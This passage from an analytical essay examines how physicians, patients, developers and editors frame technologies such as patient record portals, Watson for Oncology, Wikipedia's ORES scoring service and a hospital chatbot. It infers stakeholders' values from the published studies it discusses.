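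Later interviews support a further explanation, that physicians valued a place to think aloud and be wrong in private, which neither ownership nor authority quite describes. For *Patient-accessible online health records*, Petersson and Backman (2021) interviewed 30 doctors between September 2018 and December 2019, in a Swedish region that still had the 14-day delay. The doctors had by then had about two years' experience of online access. Some used the delay to remove a suspicion that had come to nothing, or to soften a note that sounded grumpy. One general practitioner did not always want the patient to know "what I'm thinking today". Petersson and Backman compare the record to the backstage area of a theatre, where performers can prepare out of the audience's sight.

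The doctors in this study disagreed a good deal. A paediatrician thought parents should share in the doctor's reasoning as far as possible, and an emergency doctor found that patients who already knew their results were easier to talk to. Their specialties differed from those of the doctors interviewed in 2013, so the milder tone may reflect the change of participants as much as growing familiarity with online records.

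### Did patients become more anxious?

*Electronic Health Records Are More Than a Work Tool* (Cajander and Grünloh, 2019) uses the physicians' themes to guide its analysis of patients' survey answers. Comparing what one group expects with what another experiences is a good way to test a frame. The physicians' expectations can now be compared with much larger bodies of evidence, mostly from the United States, where a federal rule has led hospitals to release nearly all results immediately since April 2021.

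Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, surveyed 13,898 patients of a medical centre in Nashville in autumn 2025, using the centre's data to confirm that each had looked at results in the previous 45 days. While waiting for their results, 28% had been at least somewhat worried. After looking, 4.6% felt more worried, and the rest felt calmer or no different. Patients whose tests could diagnose cancer were significantly more likely to become more worried (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.10), but patients with an abnormal result were not.

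If the results from Nashville also hold in Uppsala, the physicians there were wrong to expect anxiety in most patients but right to single out cancer. But the survey asked patients to recall how worried they had been before they saw the results, and relief may have affected their memory. Only about a fifth of the people who received the questionnaire completed it. The median age was 67, and older patients were less likely to become more anxious, so a younger group might have reacted worse.

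An earlier survey was less reassuring about abnormal results. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, received answers from 8,139 people at four American academic medical centres. According to Ross, Salmi and Lin (2026), in *Don’t Worry, We’ll Call You*, 16.5% of those with abnormal results in that survey worried more after reading them before a clinician made contact, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. The two surveys may differ partly because they defined "abnormal" differently. Suresh and colleagues counted anyone with at least one abnormal result, which included two-thirds of their patients, and many of those results were probably trivial.

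There is also evidence that waiting is unpleasant in itself, as the cancer patients in Uppsala had said. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2025) examined 968,774 results viewed by 290,349 patients. Patients refreshed the portal while waiting for about a quarter of these results, and did so more often for highly sensitive tests. This may be a sign of worry, but people also refresh pages when they are merely waiting for something. In the Netherlands, *Patient discourses on real-time access to test results via hospital portals* (Hulter, Weggelaar-Jansen and colleagues, 2024) found that patients described immediate access as both a source of stress and a relief from it.

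*Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* cites an American survey of over 22,000 patients in which between 3% and 5% said that their notes had made them very confused or more anxious. These low figures are less reassuring about error, because patients can misread a note without feeling confused. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Experiences of the Work Environment*, Muli, Scandurra and colleagues heard of patients in Stockholm who read their test results online and cancelled routine check-ups at which staff had planned further examinations. The Uppsala physicians had feared this kind of mistake, but the study does not show how common it is.

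### Were patients checking up on their physicians?

Moll and colleagues put a questionnaire on the Swedish portal between June and October 2016, and 2,587 people completed it. Their most common reason for reading their records was to get an overview of their medical history and treatment, and the least common was that they suspected inaccuracies. Nearly 97% were positive about the service. But only 0.61% of the people who logged in during those months completed the questionnaire, and people who disliked the service enough to stay away never saw it. The survey is good evidence that some patients had motives other than policing their physicians, but it can't reliably show how many.

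About 40% of the survey's respondents worked or had worked in health care. Overall, 68% of respondents wanted to see new information within a day, even though a physician might not have looked at it yet, and the health workers did not differ significantly from the others. This suggests that an objection to quick access may depend on whether a person is acting as a health worker or as a patient. However, the health workers were not all physicians, and people who answer a survey on a patient portal presumably like patient portals.

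The largest recent survey in the region covers 29,334 portal users in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Estonia, including 13,008 in Sweden. Hägglund, Kharko and colleagues (2023), in *The NORDeHEALTH 2022 Patient Survey*, report that 35% of the Swedish respondents had opened their records more than 20 times, which is heavy use but doesn't show why they did so. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* analyses the answers of 6,157 people from the four countries who had received mental health care. In every country, most of them agreed that reading their records helped them trust their health professionals more. Disagreement was highest in Sweden, at 11%. These results go against the fear that access would damage trust, at least among patients who chose to read and to reply.

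### Calls, messages and time spent writing

The evidence on workload is much less clear. In *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results*, Petrovskaya, Karpman and colleagues (2023) reviewed five studies. Two reported more work, two reported mostly no change and one reported less. Only two compared numbers of calls or visits before and after, and the others relied on staff reports. Staff may overestimate the work a system causes if they resent it, or underestimate the work if they championed it.

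In Stockholm, Muli and colleagues interviewed 14 staff at a primary care centre six months after its patients gained online access to their records. Most thought little had changed. They noticed slightly more phone calls, and two patients had booked consultations just to have someone explain or read out their records. One staff member accidentally revealed a serious diagnosis after assuming the patient had already read it online. The physicians in Uppsala had worried that patients would know too much before an appointment, but not that physicians would overestimate what patients knew.

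The physicians were right that patients would often see their results first. *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* notes that American patients now view more than 45% of their results before the clinician who ordered the test. It covers 205,139 patients and 829,902 results from 2024, and tests an obvious remedy, presenting results with explanations in plain language. Messages from patients fell by only 15 a week. If misunderstanding were the main reason patients write to physicians, better explanations should have helped more, unless these explanations were not very good. Steitz and colleagues' study of patients who repeatedly refresh the portal suggests that messaging may depend more on the patient than on the result. People who kept refreshing for tests that were not sensitive were more likely to send a message within 24 hours.

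Some extra work had little to do with patients' questions. Turner, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended consequences of patient online access to health records*, found that staff in British general practices had to check records and remove references to other people before patients could see the records, though the practices saved some time on printing copies. *A Theoretical Twist on the Transparency of Open Notes* collects health professionals' comments from before and after patients gained access. Afterwards, many said they had met few or no patients who had read their notes, yet some were spending longer writing notes. Part of the predicted extra work can therefore arise without any change in patients' behaviour, because professionals write differently when they expect patients to read their notes.

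Opinions also seem to become milder where access is routine. In *General Practices' Experiences With Patients' Web-Based Access to Medical Records*, which covers 523 Dutch practices, many staff described their experience as neither positive nor negative, and few described it as mostly negative. Practices that introduced access early were more positive than those that introduced it later. The early adopters may have been enthusiastic before they had any experience with access, as may the Swedish physicians who had logged in themselves.

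### When patients would rather know

A physician who sincerely believed that patients would panic had a reason to protect them, even if most patients turned out to be calm, so a wrong prediction does not count against the inference about values. The later evidence is more useful in a second interview. If the physician drops the objection or limits it to cancer tests after hearing that about one patient in twenty became more worried, this supports Grünloh's view that the two sides shared a value. The analyst should suspect that authority or workload mattered more all along if the physician instead finds a new objection each time the evidence refutes an old one.

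The surveys also suggest that patients value more than peace of mind. Among the patients in Nashville who felt worse after looking at their results, 79.5% still planned to look at the next ones immediately. If peace of mind were all they cared about, many of them should have preferred to wait. Some may have thought waiting would be even worse, but others probably want to know what is happening in their bodies even when it upsets them. A physician who proves that early access causes anxiety has not addressed these patients' reason for wanting it. Liz Salmi, who co-wrote *Don't Worry, We'll Call You*, has lived with a brain tumour for more than a decade. She writes that she would prefer to hear her scan results from her oncologist in person, but not if it meant waiting another 24 hours.

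## AI systems in hospitals and on Wikipedia

The portal in Uppsala displayed what physicians had written, so anyone who logged in could see what it did. An AI system that recommends a cancer treatment or scores an edit to an encyclopedia is harder to inspect. Its stakeholders may know little about it beyond its output and what they have been told. Researchers have interviewed stakeholders about several systems in daily use. Few of these studies set out to infer values from frames, but an analyst can re-sort their results to do so.

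### Watson for Oncology in Hangzhou

IBM's question-answering system, Watson, became famous in 2011 when it beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. A later version, Watson for Oncology, ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. In December 2016, the Zhejiang Provincial Hospital of Traditional Chinese Medicine in Hangzhou became the first hospital in China to adopt it. A year later, 42 public hospitals had it.

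*Mapping the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Sun and Medaglia, 2019) compares what three groups saw as obstacles to adopting Watson. It draws on 22 policy documents and 19 interviews: five with doctors and managers at the hospital, ten with staff of IBM China and two local firms that supported the system, and four with policy-makers from two national government bodies.

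A patient who wanted Watson asked for it when booking an appointment and paid an extra fee, which one doctor put at 2,500 yuan. The doctor entered the patient's symptoms, history and test results. Watson then sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and listed supporting articles and clinical data. A team of at least five doctors discussed the report and approved a plan. Fifty patients used Watson free of charge during a trial. After that, two or three patients a week asked for it, bringing the total to about 130 by October 2017.

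No problem came up in all three groups. Only hospital staff mentioned cost. One said that patients found the fee too expensive, and another that the hospital had hoped for profits but made none. If about 80 patients paid 2,500 yuan each, the hospital took in 200,000 yuan and needed five doctors for every case, which may explain the lack of profit. Managers at the IT firms spoke at length about Chinese society, which in their view lacked an innovative spirit and misunderstood AI, but they raised no problem with the technology itself. The policy-makers' problem with the technology was that nobody outside the firms knew how the algorithms reached their results. They also worried about a foreign company holding Chinese patients' data.

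### Sorting the answers by frame

Sun and Medaglia used framing only as a loose guide to what each group found difficult, and did not divide the answers into nature, strategy and use. The table below is a reanalysis that divides their published findings this way. They did not propose the candidate values in its last column. Their questions suit this division fairly well, because they asked what Watson could do, why hospitals would want it and how people used it in their everyday work.

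| Group | Nature of technology | Technology strategy | Technology in use | Candidate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | Needs structured data and cannot read scans | Meant to bring in profits, but has not | Five doctors must sign each plan; patients find it expensive | The hospital's finances, affordability, doctors' time |
| IT firms | Like a scanner, which doctors use without knowing how it works | A chance to innovate that China is slow to take | Doctors expect too much and are then disappointed; hospitals are unsure what the rules allow | Innovation, legal certainty |
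| Policy-makers | A "black box" that keeps learning | Foreign firms may run experiments but will not get wider support | Hospitals will not share the data that AI needs | Safety, accountability, national security |

The clearest incongruence concerns the nature of the technology. A government official said that nobody would know what had gone wrong if Watson made a faulty diagnosis, and called this "very dangerous". A manager at IBM China replied, in effect, that doctors don't know the principles of a CT or MRI scanner either and aren't afraid of it, and that they needed a standard for judging how well the AI performed. Both may have been concerned for patients' safety but disagreed about whether it requires understanding how the system works, much as physicians and patients in Uppsala disagreed about what would keep patients calm. But IBM also stood to gain if customers stopped asking about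 the algorithms, so the manager's remark is weaker evidence of a concern for safety than the official's. The comparison with scanners also has a weakness, because a radiologist can often see that a scan has gone wrong, whereas a bad treatment recommendation may look just like a good one.

The hospital's interest in its finances is better supported than most other entries in the table. A doctor at a public hospital has little reason to make up a hope of profit, because concern for patients would sound nobler.

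The value behind the complaint about five doctors is less certain. The doctor who made it called the arrangement a "heavy burden" and mentioned that all five had to sign the report. The doctor may have objected to the time this took, or to taking responsibility for a plan that software had drafted. An analyst could tell which by asking whether the doctor would still mind if signing took one minute.

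Doctors reported that Watson's recommendations matched their own about 80% of the time, which would mean a disagreement for about 26 of the 130 patients. A doctor who wants confirmation will see those 26 cases as errors, while one who wants a second opinion will see them as the only cases in which Watson was worth paying for. Because the figure measures agreement rather than patient outcomes, it cannot show who is right.

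Values may explain some of these differences. Watson was trained mainly on data from North American patients. According to one of the hospital's doctors, Chinese patients prefer surgery for cancer, whereas Western medicine focuses more on managing it as a chronic disease. If Watson ranked surgery low, the ranking might therefore reflect evidence about survival or another country's view of how to live with a tumour, and the doctor reading it could not easily tell which.

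### What each group left out

Sun and Medaglia suggest, plausibly, that the IT managers knew about technological problems but had no interest in voicing them. In this account, the managers wanted to promote AI and would have had to fix technological problems themselves, while users would have to deal with social ones. The hospital staff were the only group that did not mention AI replacing doctors, which Sun and Medaglia find paradoxical. It is less paradoxical given that one of the five staff was a vice director, three headed departments, and every plan required five doctors, so they had little reason to fear for their own jobs.

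What people leave out is weaker evidence than what they say, and Sun and Medaglia are not always clear about who said what. They report that hospital staff raised no social challenges, but they give the hospital doctor's remark about surgery as an example of one. They also attribute two remarks to people from IT firms, one about patients' distrust and one about the misuse of data, although the codes beside them belong to hospital doctors. These may be writing errors, but in a group of five, moving one remark can create or remove a finding.

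Sun and Medaglia counted 88 mentions of goals in 22 policy documents, of which 44 were economic, 36 social and 8 technological. They see a contradiction between this and the interviews, in which no policy-maker mentioned an economic challenge. But an official can want an industry to grow without seeing any economic obstacle to it. The documents are good evidence that the government hoped for economic growth from new technology, but none was specifically about AI in healthcare, so they are poor evidence of why it would want Watson in cancer care.

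Sun and Medaglia did not interview patients. They explain that doctors were the system's users, that the hospital refused access for privacy reasons, and that some patients died during the study. These reasons are understandable, but as a result, everything in the study about patients' distrust of AI comes from other people. Some patients had asked for Watson and paid for it. They may have wanted a second opinion informed by American practice, the attention of five doctors, or the feeling that they had tried everything.

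IBM no longer offers Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The product's end does not show which group in Hangzhou understood the system best, since a product can fail because of its price, its performance or its owner's other plans.

### A recruiting tool for Wikipedia's volunteers

The doctors in Hangzhou had no say in how IBM built Watson. On Wikipedia, editors can argue with the people who make their software, and sometimes stop them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted value sensitive design to this setting. Their method has five steps:

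1. Find out who the stakeholders are and what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that reflect those values, and build prototypes.
3. Settle how to recruit participants and test the prototypes in ways the community accepts.
4. Deploy the algorithms, collect reactions and revise.
5. Evaluate whether people accept the result, whether it is accurate and what it does to the community.

The researchers tried the method on a tool that suggested new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve articles on one subject, such as military history. In the first step, 59 members of 17 projects answered questions posted on the projects' discussion pages. Some organisers preferred to recruit experienced editors, who already knew the rules, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep beginners, who were leaving in large numbers. The organisers did not want software to send the invitations, and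 one wrote that the aim was not "to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

These answers shaped the design. The tool recommended people, and the organisers decided whom to invite. Zhu and colleagues ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999, because in a single list the experienced editors might have crowded out the beginners. Organisers then noticed that the tool was recommending people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, so the researchers added a filter. The researchers also rewrote their explanations of the recommendations, because the organisers did not find the research cited in them helpful.

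Over six months the tool made 385 recommendations, and organisers invited 34% of the experienced newcomers and 32% of the beginners. By that measure, the design served both the organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. Zhu and colleagues also compared each person's edits within the project in the week before and the week after. Among experienced newcomers, edits fell by 62% if they received no message and by 19% if an organiser had invited them. Among beginners, however, an invitation made no detectable difference, and some could not find the project's page. The designers had intended to help beginners and the organisers had cooperated, but in van de Poel's terms the value was not realized.

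Even the result for experienced newcomers is uncertain, because organisers chose whom to invite and may have picked those who would have stayed anyway. Standard invitations that the researchers sent to randomly chosen editors had no detectable effect. In the first step, the researchers also identified newcomers' needs from earlier research instead of asking newcomers. A few conversations with beginners might have revealed that they did not yet know what a WikiProject was.

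### Sixteen people on ORES

Two years later, some of the same researchers studied a much more widely used system. ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, went online in 2015 and used machine learning to predict whether an edit to Wikipedia was damaging, whether its author had acted in good faith, and how good an article was. Editors seldom used it directly. Volunteers and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, built its scores into tools that highlighted suspicious edits for people to check.

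Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people: five with roles at the foundation, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. They had expected the groups to emphasise different values but found no obvious conflict between groups. Instead, they identified five values that the groups shared:

- reducing the work of maintaining the encyclopedia
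- keeping human judgement as the final authority
- supporting the different ways in which people work
- engaging positively with all kinds of editors, especially newcomers
- establishing which people and algorithms the community can trust

ORES's creator, Aaron Halfaker, also wanted anyone to be able to reproduce its scores, because an earlier system had stored its scores only temporarily. He hoped that other people would use ORES to experiment with new tools for quality control.

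The interviewees agreed more on values than on what ORES was for. Halfaker saw it as a foundation for experiments. Editors who patrolled new edits treated it as a filter for deciding where to look first. A fairly new editor hoped for an "empathetic" algorithm that would explain what was wrong with an edit and how to do it properly.

The agreement might have been weaker with other participants. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they struggled to recruit newcomers. The least experienced of the seven editors had made about 300 edits, so none would have counted as a beginner in Zhu and colleagues' study. People who left Wikipedia because software had undone their first contributions did not take part, although they are most likely to say that the system had served other people's values. The interviewers also asked for ideas about ORES's future development, which invited suggestions for improving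 it more than doubts about whether it should exist.

Halfaker was an interviewee and one of the paper's authors. The team excluded him from the analysis and from writing the results, and posted a draft for Wikipedia's editors to criticise. The editors who replied confirmed the five values and stressed human authority. Asking for this feedback is a better check than most interview studies attempt, but people who read and answer such notices are usually established members too.

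### Where to set the threshold

ORES gave each edit a score, and somebody had to decide how high a score should be before a tool flagged the edit. Two measures describe the result. If a tool flags *D* damaging edits and *G* good ones, and misses *M* damaging ones, then

precision = *D* / (*D* + *G*)

recall = *D* / (*D* + *M*)

Lowering the threshold catches more damaging edits but also flags more good ones. Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a page on the site where Wikimedia's developers track their work, gives an example for English Wikipedia. At a threshold of 0.148, the model caught 90.8% of damaging edits, and reviewers could skip 74.3% of all edits.

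If 400 of 10,000 edits are damaging, the tool flags 2,570 edits at this threshold, of which 363 are damaging and 2,207 are good, so its precision is about 14%. A volunteer who checks only the flagged edits can skip nearly three-quarters of all edits and miss only 37 damaging ones. A bot that reversed every flagged edit would undo about six good edits for each damaging one.

The right threshold therefore depends on who acts on the score. One editor told Smith and colleagues that ORES was there to make lists for people to look at, so it did not need to be very restrictive. Another would give the software some leeway as long as people were watching it. Both would accept false alarms because they valued human authority and expected someone to exercise it.

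A developer on Spanish Wikipedia built a bot, Patrobot, without that safeguard. It reversed any edit that ORES scored as more likely to be vandalism than not. The developer had taken the score at face value, but at that setting the model's precision was only 25%, so three out of four reversals were mistakes. The bot ran for weeks, and the community could not switch it off. Halfaker advised setting the precision first and then getting as much recall as possible. He had wanted to make experiments like Patrobot easy to run, and he admitted that another developer who missed the documentation could easily repeat the mistake.

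Analysts who ask people about errors need to say exactly which error they mean. Smith and colleagues use "positive" inconsistently. They first describe a false positive as a good edit that ORES predicts to be damaging, but later suggest minimising false negatives for an automatic bot, which makes sense only if a "positive" is now a good edit. It is safer to ask an editor, "Would you rather the tool missed a piece of vandalism or wrongly accused a beginner of it?"

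Values also affected what information the model could use. Halfaker decided that ORES should ignore the warnings an editor had received, because he did not want it to consult "rap sheets". He estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits people had to review, and it still bothered him. His willingness to accept the extra work is stronger evidence than a statement of principle that he valued giving editors a fresh start, though other people did most of the reviewing. ORES did consider whether editors were registered and how experienced they were, and Smith and colleagues warn that this could put all newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer might reasonably object to being penalised for inexperience when the model ignores records of bad behaviour.

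Some of what people disliked came from the tools built on ORES. Huggle, a program for finding and reversing vandalism, had no button for editing a page, so correcting an edit was inconvenient and reviewers often reversed ones that were nearly good. A better model would not have fixed this, though a newcomer whose edit was reversed might blame the algorithm.

### What has replaced ORES

In 2023 Wikimedia announced that it would move ORES's models to a new system, Lift Wing, and shut down the old servers in early 2024 because they were reaching the end of their planned life. The old models were also available on Lift Wing, so little may have changed for editors at first. The ORES name was still in use in early 2026, when a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator described "ORES/LiftWing" failing to filter recent edits.

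The change to the models is bigger. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* describes new models, called Revert Risk, as a more precise alternative to the ones for damage and good faith. Whether they are better depends partly on what people want to do with them. A volunteer developer had told Smith and colleagues that hunting vandals and helping well-meaning beginners were different tasks, and that someone who switched between them could become impatient with the beginners. Separate scores for damage and good faith let an editor find harmful edits that were made in good faith, which a single score for the risk of reversal does not allow, however accurate it is.

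Wikimedia has also used Revert Risk in Automoderator, which reverses edits without waiting for a person. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, it acts on edits that score above a threshold each community can set. It is not obvious whether this respects human judgement as the final authority. One of the volunteer developers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed would have accepted an accurate bot as long as somebody had a "stop" button. Others spoke of people making the final decision on each edit. The interviewers did not need to separate these views because both led to the same design for a tool that only made lists, but somebody would have to ask again about Automoderator.

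### A chatbot that a hospital withdrew

Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, studied a chatbot they call ChatAI, which a start-up had supplied to a government hospital with about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. Staff could ask it on their phones who was on duty, what a guideline recommended or which drugs the pharmacy stocked. In a pilot in the emergency department, it cut the time to check the roster from two or three minutes to between five and ten seconds. The hospital introduced it more widely in December 2023 and withdrew it on 28 February 2025.

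Yeow and colleagues interviewed twelve doctors, nurses and pharmacists, three members of the hospital's innovation team and one person from the start-up, and read the minutes of 19 meetings. They looked for poor fits between the chatbot and the hospital's people, processes and equipment and did not compare frames, but their account still shows that groups understood the chatbot differently. The innovation team saw it as a faster way to find information. Many senior doctors, who received the first licences, thought it redundant because they could look things up on their office computers. The people who had to keep each department's information up to date saw it as extra work with no obvious benefit to themselves.

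The senior doctors already had fast access because they had desks, so it would be wrong to infer that they cared less about speed. When the innovation team gave licences to junior doctors and nurses, who spent the day moving around the hospital, activations and queries rose fourfold. The two groups could hold the same value and still disagree about the tool because they worked in different places. Asking where and when somebody would use a system is an easy way to avoid mistaking a difference in working conditions for a difference in values.

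Decisions by the hospital and the outside agency that ran its IT then made the chatbot less useful. The agency required approval for every upload, and the approvals fell behind. The hospital moved its duty roster to a new app that could not connect to ChatAI, so the chatbot lost its most popular information. The agency may have been protecting patients' or staff's data, but none of the 16 interviewees worked there, so its values can only be guessed from its rules. Interviews ran from March 2024 to May 2025, so some interviewees may have been describing the chatbot before it lost the roster and others after.

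### What AI changes for the analyst

People who cannot see how a system works tend to compare it to something they know. The manager at IBM China compared the system to a scanner, and a Wikipedia editor said he could drive a BMW without knowing how it worked. These comparisons help an analyst because they often imply a view about who should deal with errors. A driver relies on the manufacturer and the garage, but the editor also wanted trusted users to be able to report when ORES was wrong. A good follow-up question is therefore what the person would do, and whom they would call, if the system made a mistake.

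Publishing the code does not remove the problem. Unlike Watson's algorithms, which were secret, ORES was open for anyone to study, but the developer of Patrobot still misread its scores. People may also trust one part of a system and not another. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?*, a case study of a European airline that uses AI in three areas of its operations, treats trust and distrust as attitudes that can coexist. Some staff judged AI by whether it calculated consistently, others by whether its output suited the situation and someone could be held accountable for it. An employee might trust a system to process data but distrust it on an ethical question. When the doctors in Hangzhou said that patients did not trust Watson, it would have helped to ask which tasks the patients did not trust it to do.

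Interviews go out of date when a system is retrained or updated. Watson's knowledge base changed every week, so a doctor who gave up on it in March might have been wrong about it by October. The analyst should note which version each person means and ask long-time users whether the system has changed. If they have not noticed a change that the developers consider large, the developers' and users' frames have probably diverged.

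An outside vendor adds stakeholders whom people at the organisation may not think to mention. In Hangzhou, one local firm trained the doctors and another translated the system from English to Chinese. A translator's choice between "recommended" and "advised" may have affected how doctors understood Watson's rankings, but the interviews focused on obstacles to adoption and provide no evidence about this. The vendor's staff also know things that the hospital does not, and have commercial reasons not to disclose them.

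It helps when a system's makers belong to the community, because people can question them, but this does not give everyone an equal say. Halfaker worried that too much depended on him and that Wikipedians could lose control of ORES. When Wikimedia announced that it was shutting the old system down, it gave ageing servers and cost as the reasons and did not cite editors' values. At the insurer, an analyst could ask the vendor who can change the scoring model without telling its customers, and then ask the recruiter how she would notice a change.

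## Interpretations of general-purpose AI models

Watson ranked cancer treatments and ORES scored edits, so an analyst who asked people about either system could assume they all had roughly the same task in mind. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single task. Suppose the recruiter stops using the CV tool and has a chatbot summarise applications instead. The applicant used the same chatbot to write his CV, and the recruiter's manager uses it to plan holidays. If an analyst asked the three of them what the chatbot is, they could give quite different answers without disagreeing.

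Questions about strategy are also harder to ask. At Alpha, the chief information officer could explain why the firm had bought Notes. A chatbot's developer has reasons for releasing it, and may publish principles for its behaviour, but the insurer has its own reasons for buying it, and the applicant has his own for opening an account. Use varies even among companies that pay for the same product. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) analyses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies. Firms differed in whether and when they adopted it, workers differed in how much they used it, and tasks varied by industry, job and seniority. The records exclude personal accounts, so they would not cover the applicant or a recruiter who used her own account at work.

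### Almost anyone may be a stakeholder

A job applicant is a direct stakeholder of a chatbot when he writes his CV with it and an indirect one when a recruiter pastes that CV into it. Most people probably have some such connection to a widely used model. Researchers in value sensitive design have narrowed the category of stakeholders to people whom a technology "significantly" implicates, but they still have to decide for themselves what is significant. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) argues that this leaves room for questionable moral judgements.

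*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) suggests several considerations for choosing among indirect stakeholders, rather than a formula: who has little say in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm, now or later, and who may benefit in unplanned ways. Its example is a model that helps physicians take notes, which affects patients who never use it. These questions are fairly easy to answer for note-taking but nearly impossible to answer for a language model in general, because who it is most likely to harm depends on how people use it.

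*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) similarly proposes giving the public a say in particular applications of foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. It focuses on applications because the models' developers are mostly big technology companies that do not answer to any particular community and want their models to do well at an unlimited range of tasks. Focusing on particular applications is sensible for an analyst too, although a study of one application will miss decisions that the developer makes for every use, such as what to train the model on.

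### What AI professionals make of AI

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of "AI", which they still talk about as if it were one thing. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 posts published by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also conducted 57 interviews with 44 people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times.

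To find topics in the texts, the researchers represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. An algorithm then searched for a limited set of topic vectors from which it could approximately rebuild the vector *v* of any word:

*v* ≈ *c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*a*ₙ

Each *a* is a topic and each *c* is that topic's weight in the word, with most weights at zero. The researchers then labelled each topic based on the words closest to it. For example, they used the label "Criminal Justice" for the topic near "police", "courts" and "judicial".

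Anthis and colleagues call these topics "atomic frames", which people combine to suit their interests. An entrepreneur might connect computer chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic might connect them with fear. But the topics show only which words people use in similar ways. They don't show which groups hold which beliefs, so they fall well short of frames in Orlikowski and Gash's sense. Some of the labels also rest on odd evidence. For example, the five words nearest to the topic called Banking include "profound" and "jones_artwork".

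The interviews reveal more about what people thought. Participants discussed topics from early versions of the model and could raise others. One researcher coded all the interviews. Anthis and colleagues defend this as common in sociology, and argue that requiring agreement between coders can force interpretive research into an unsuitable mould. They identify three main debates:

- *Method* concerns how to build AI, either top-down from rules that experts write or bottom-up by learning from data. One data scientist complained that models had failed during the pandemic because they relied on correlations instead of causes.
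- *Mind* concerns what an AI system is, from a tool to something like a coworker. A software engineer called the coworker idea "a marketing ploy", while another participant was willing to call a chatbot an "early proto-entity".
- *Morality* concerns how to use AI, and especially whether to slow its development down or speed it up. A data scientist from India compared AI companies to the British manufacturers who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as cloth. A researcher saw no reason to go on discussing ethics, because he had already settled his own.

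The study also describes four challenges that lead people to adopt one frame or another. The first is the pace of change, which gave one AI policy manager difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". The second is explaining their work to outsiders, and one woman told her family that she sold data. The third is deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society, for which people most often blamed the data. The fourth is making trade-offs, such as between fairness and accuracy or personalisation and privacy.

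People's comments about responsibility and trade-offs are the most useful evidence of values, but they need careful interpretation. A developer who blames the data may care a great deal about bias and simply not want to be at fault. One data scientist saw no conflict between ethics and profit because he believed nobody would buy a model they could not trust. That belief does not show what he would choose if customers would buy one anyway. An entrepreneur called Erik had made such a choice when a government offered his company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships and he argued against it. Since he stood to lose business, his objection is much better evidence of what he valued.

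### Method, mind and morality beside nature, strategy and use

Anthis and colleagues cite Orlikowski and Gash but do not sort their own findings into nature, strategy and use. The table below is a reanalysis that does so.

| Part of the frame | Closest findings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of technology | The debates over method and mind | Which system each person has in mind |
| Technology strategy | The debate over morality; trade-offs | An organisation that chose the technology and could judge its success |
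| Technology in use | Scattered remarks, such as one man's decision to have humanlike conversations only with humans | What people do with a particular model from day to day |

The findings fit the nature of technology well and the other two parts, strategy and use, poorly. Unlike the views on strategy at Alpha, the debate over morality is about what the whole world should do, which none of the interviewees could decide. Even the AI policy manager described his role as giving information to others, who would then choose. Someone who cannot act on an opinion about slowing down AI gives up little by holding it, so the opinion is weaker evidence of a value than Erik's refusal. The gap under use exists partly because the interviewer began with topics from newspapers and Twitter and did not watch anyone work.

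The interviews ended in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT and Claude became available. The software engineer who dismissed the coworker idea added "at least so far", and he might answer differently about later models. The two rounds are also difficult to compare. Of the 30 people interviewed in 2021, 17 did not return, and 14 of those interviewed in 2023 were new, so a change in the answers could reflect a change of participants.

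The researchers found their interviewees through the attendance lists of online events about AI. All spoke English, half lived in the United States and 77% were men. One man sold customer service chatbots, but the researchers did not select anyone for having received poor service from one. Newspapers and verified accounts add other views, mostly from people who already had a public platform. Anthis and colleagues mention that children now use "That's AI" as an insult, but they interviewed no children and acknowledge that this example did not come from their results.

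### Designers using AI to design AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about values while they work on a specific task. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to invent an AI product that would support designers three years from now. Each designer chose one value from a list of ten, which included privacy, autonomy and creativity, and developed an idea with their usual generative AI tools. They thought aloud as they worked, sketched the result and then gave a 45-minute interview.

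Most of the designers chose efficiency. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suspect that the AI tools designers use every day had narrowed what they could imagine. This may be true, but the task was to help designers at work, and one participant chose efficiency because of tight deadlines and badly allocated resources at their studio. Someone who had never used AI might have chosen efficiency for the same reasons.

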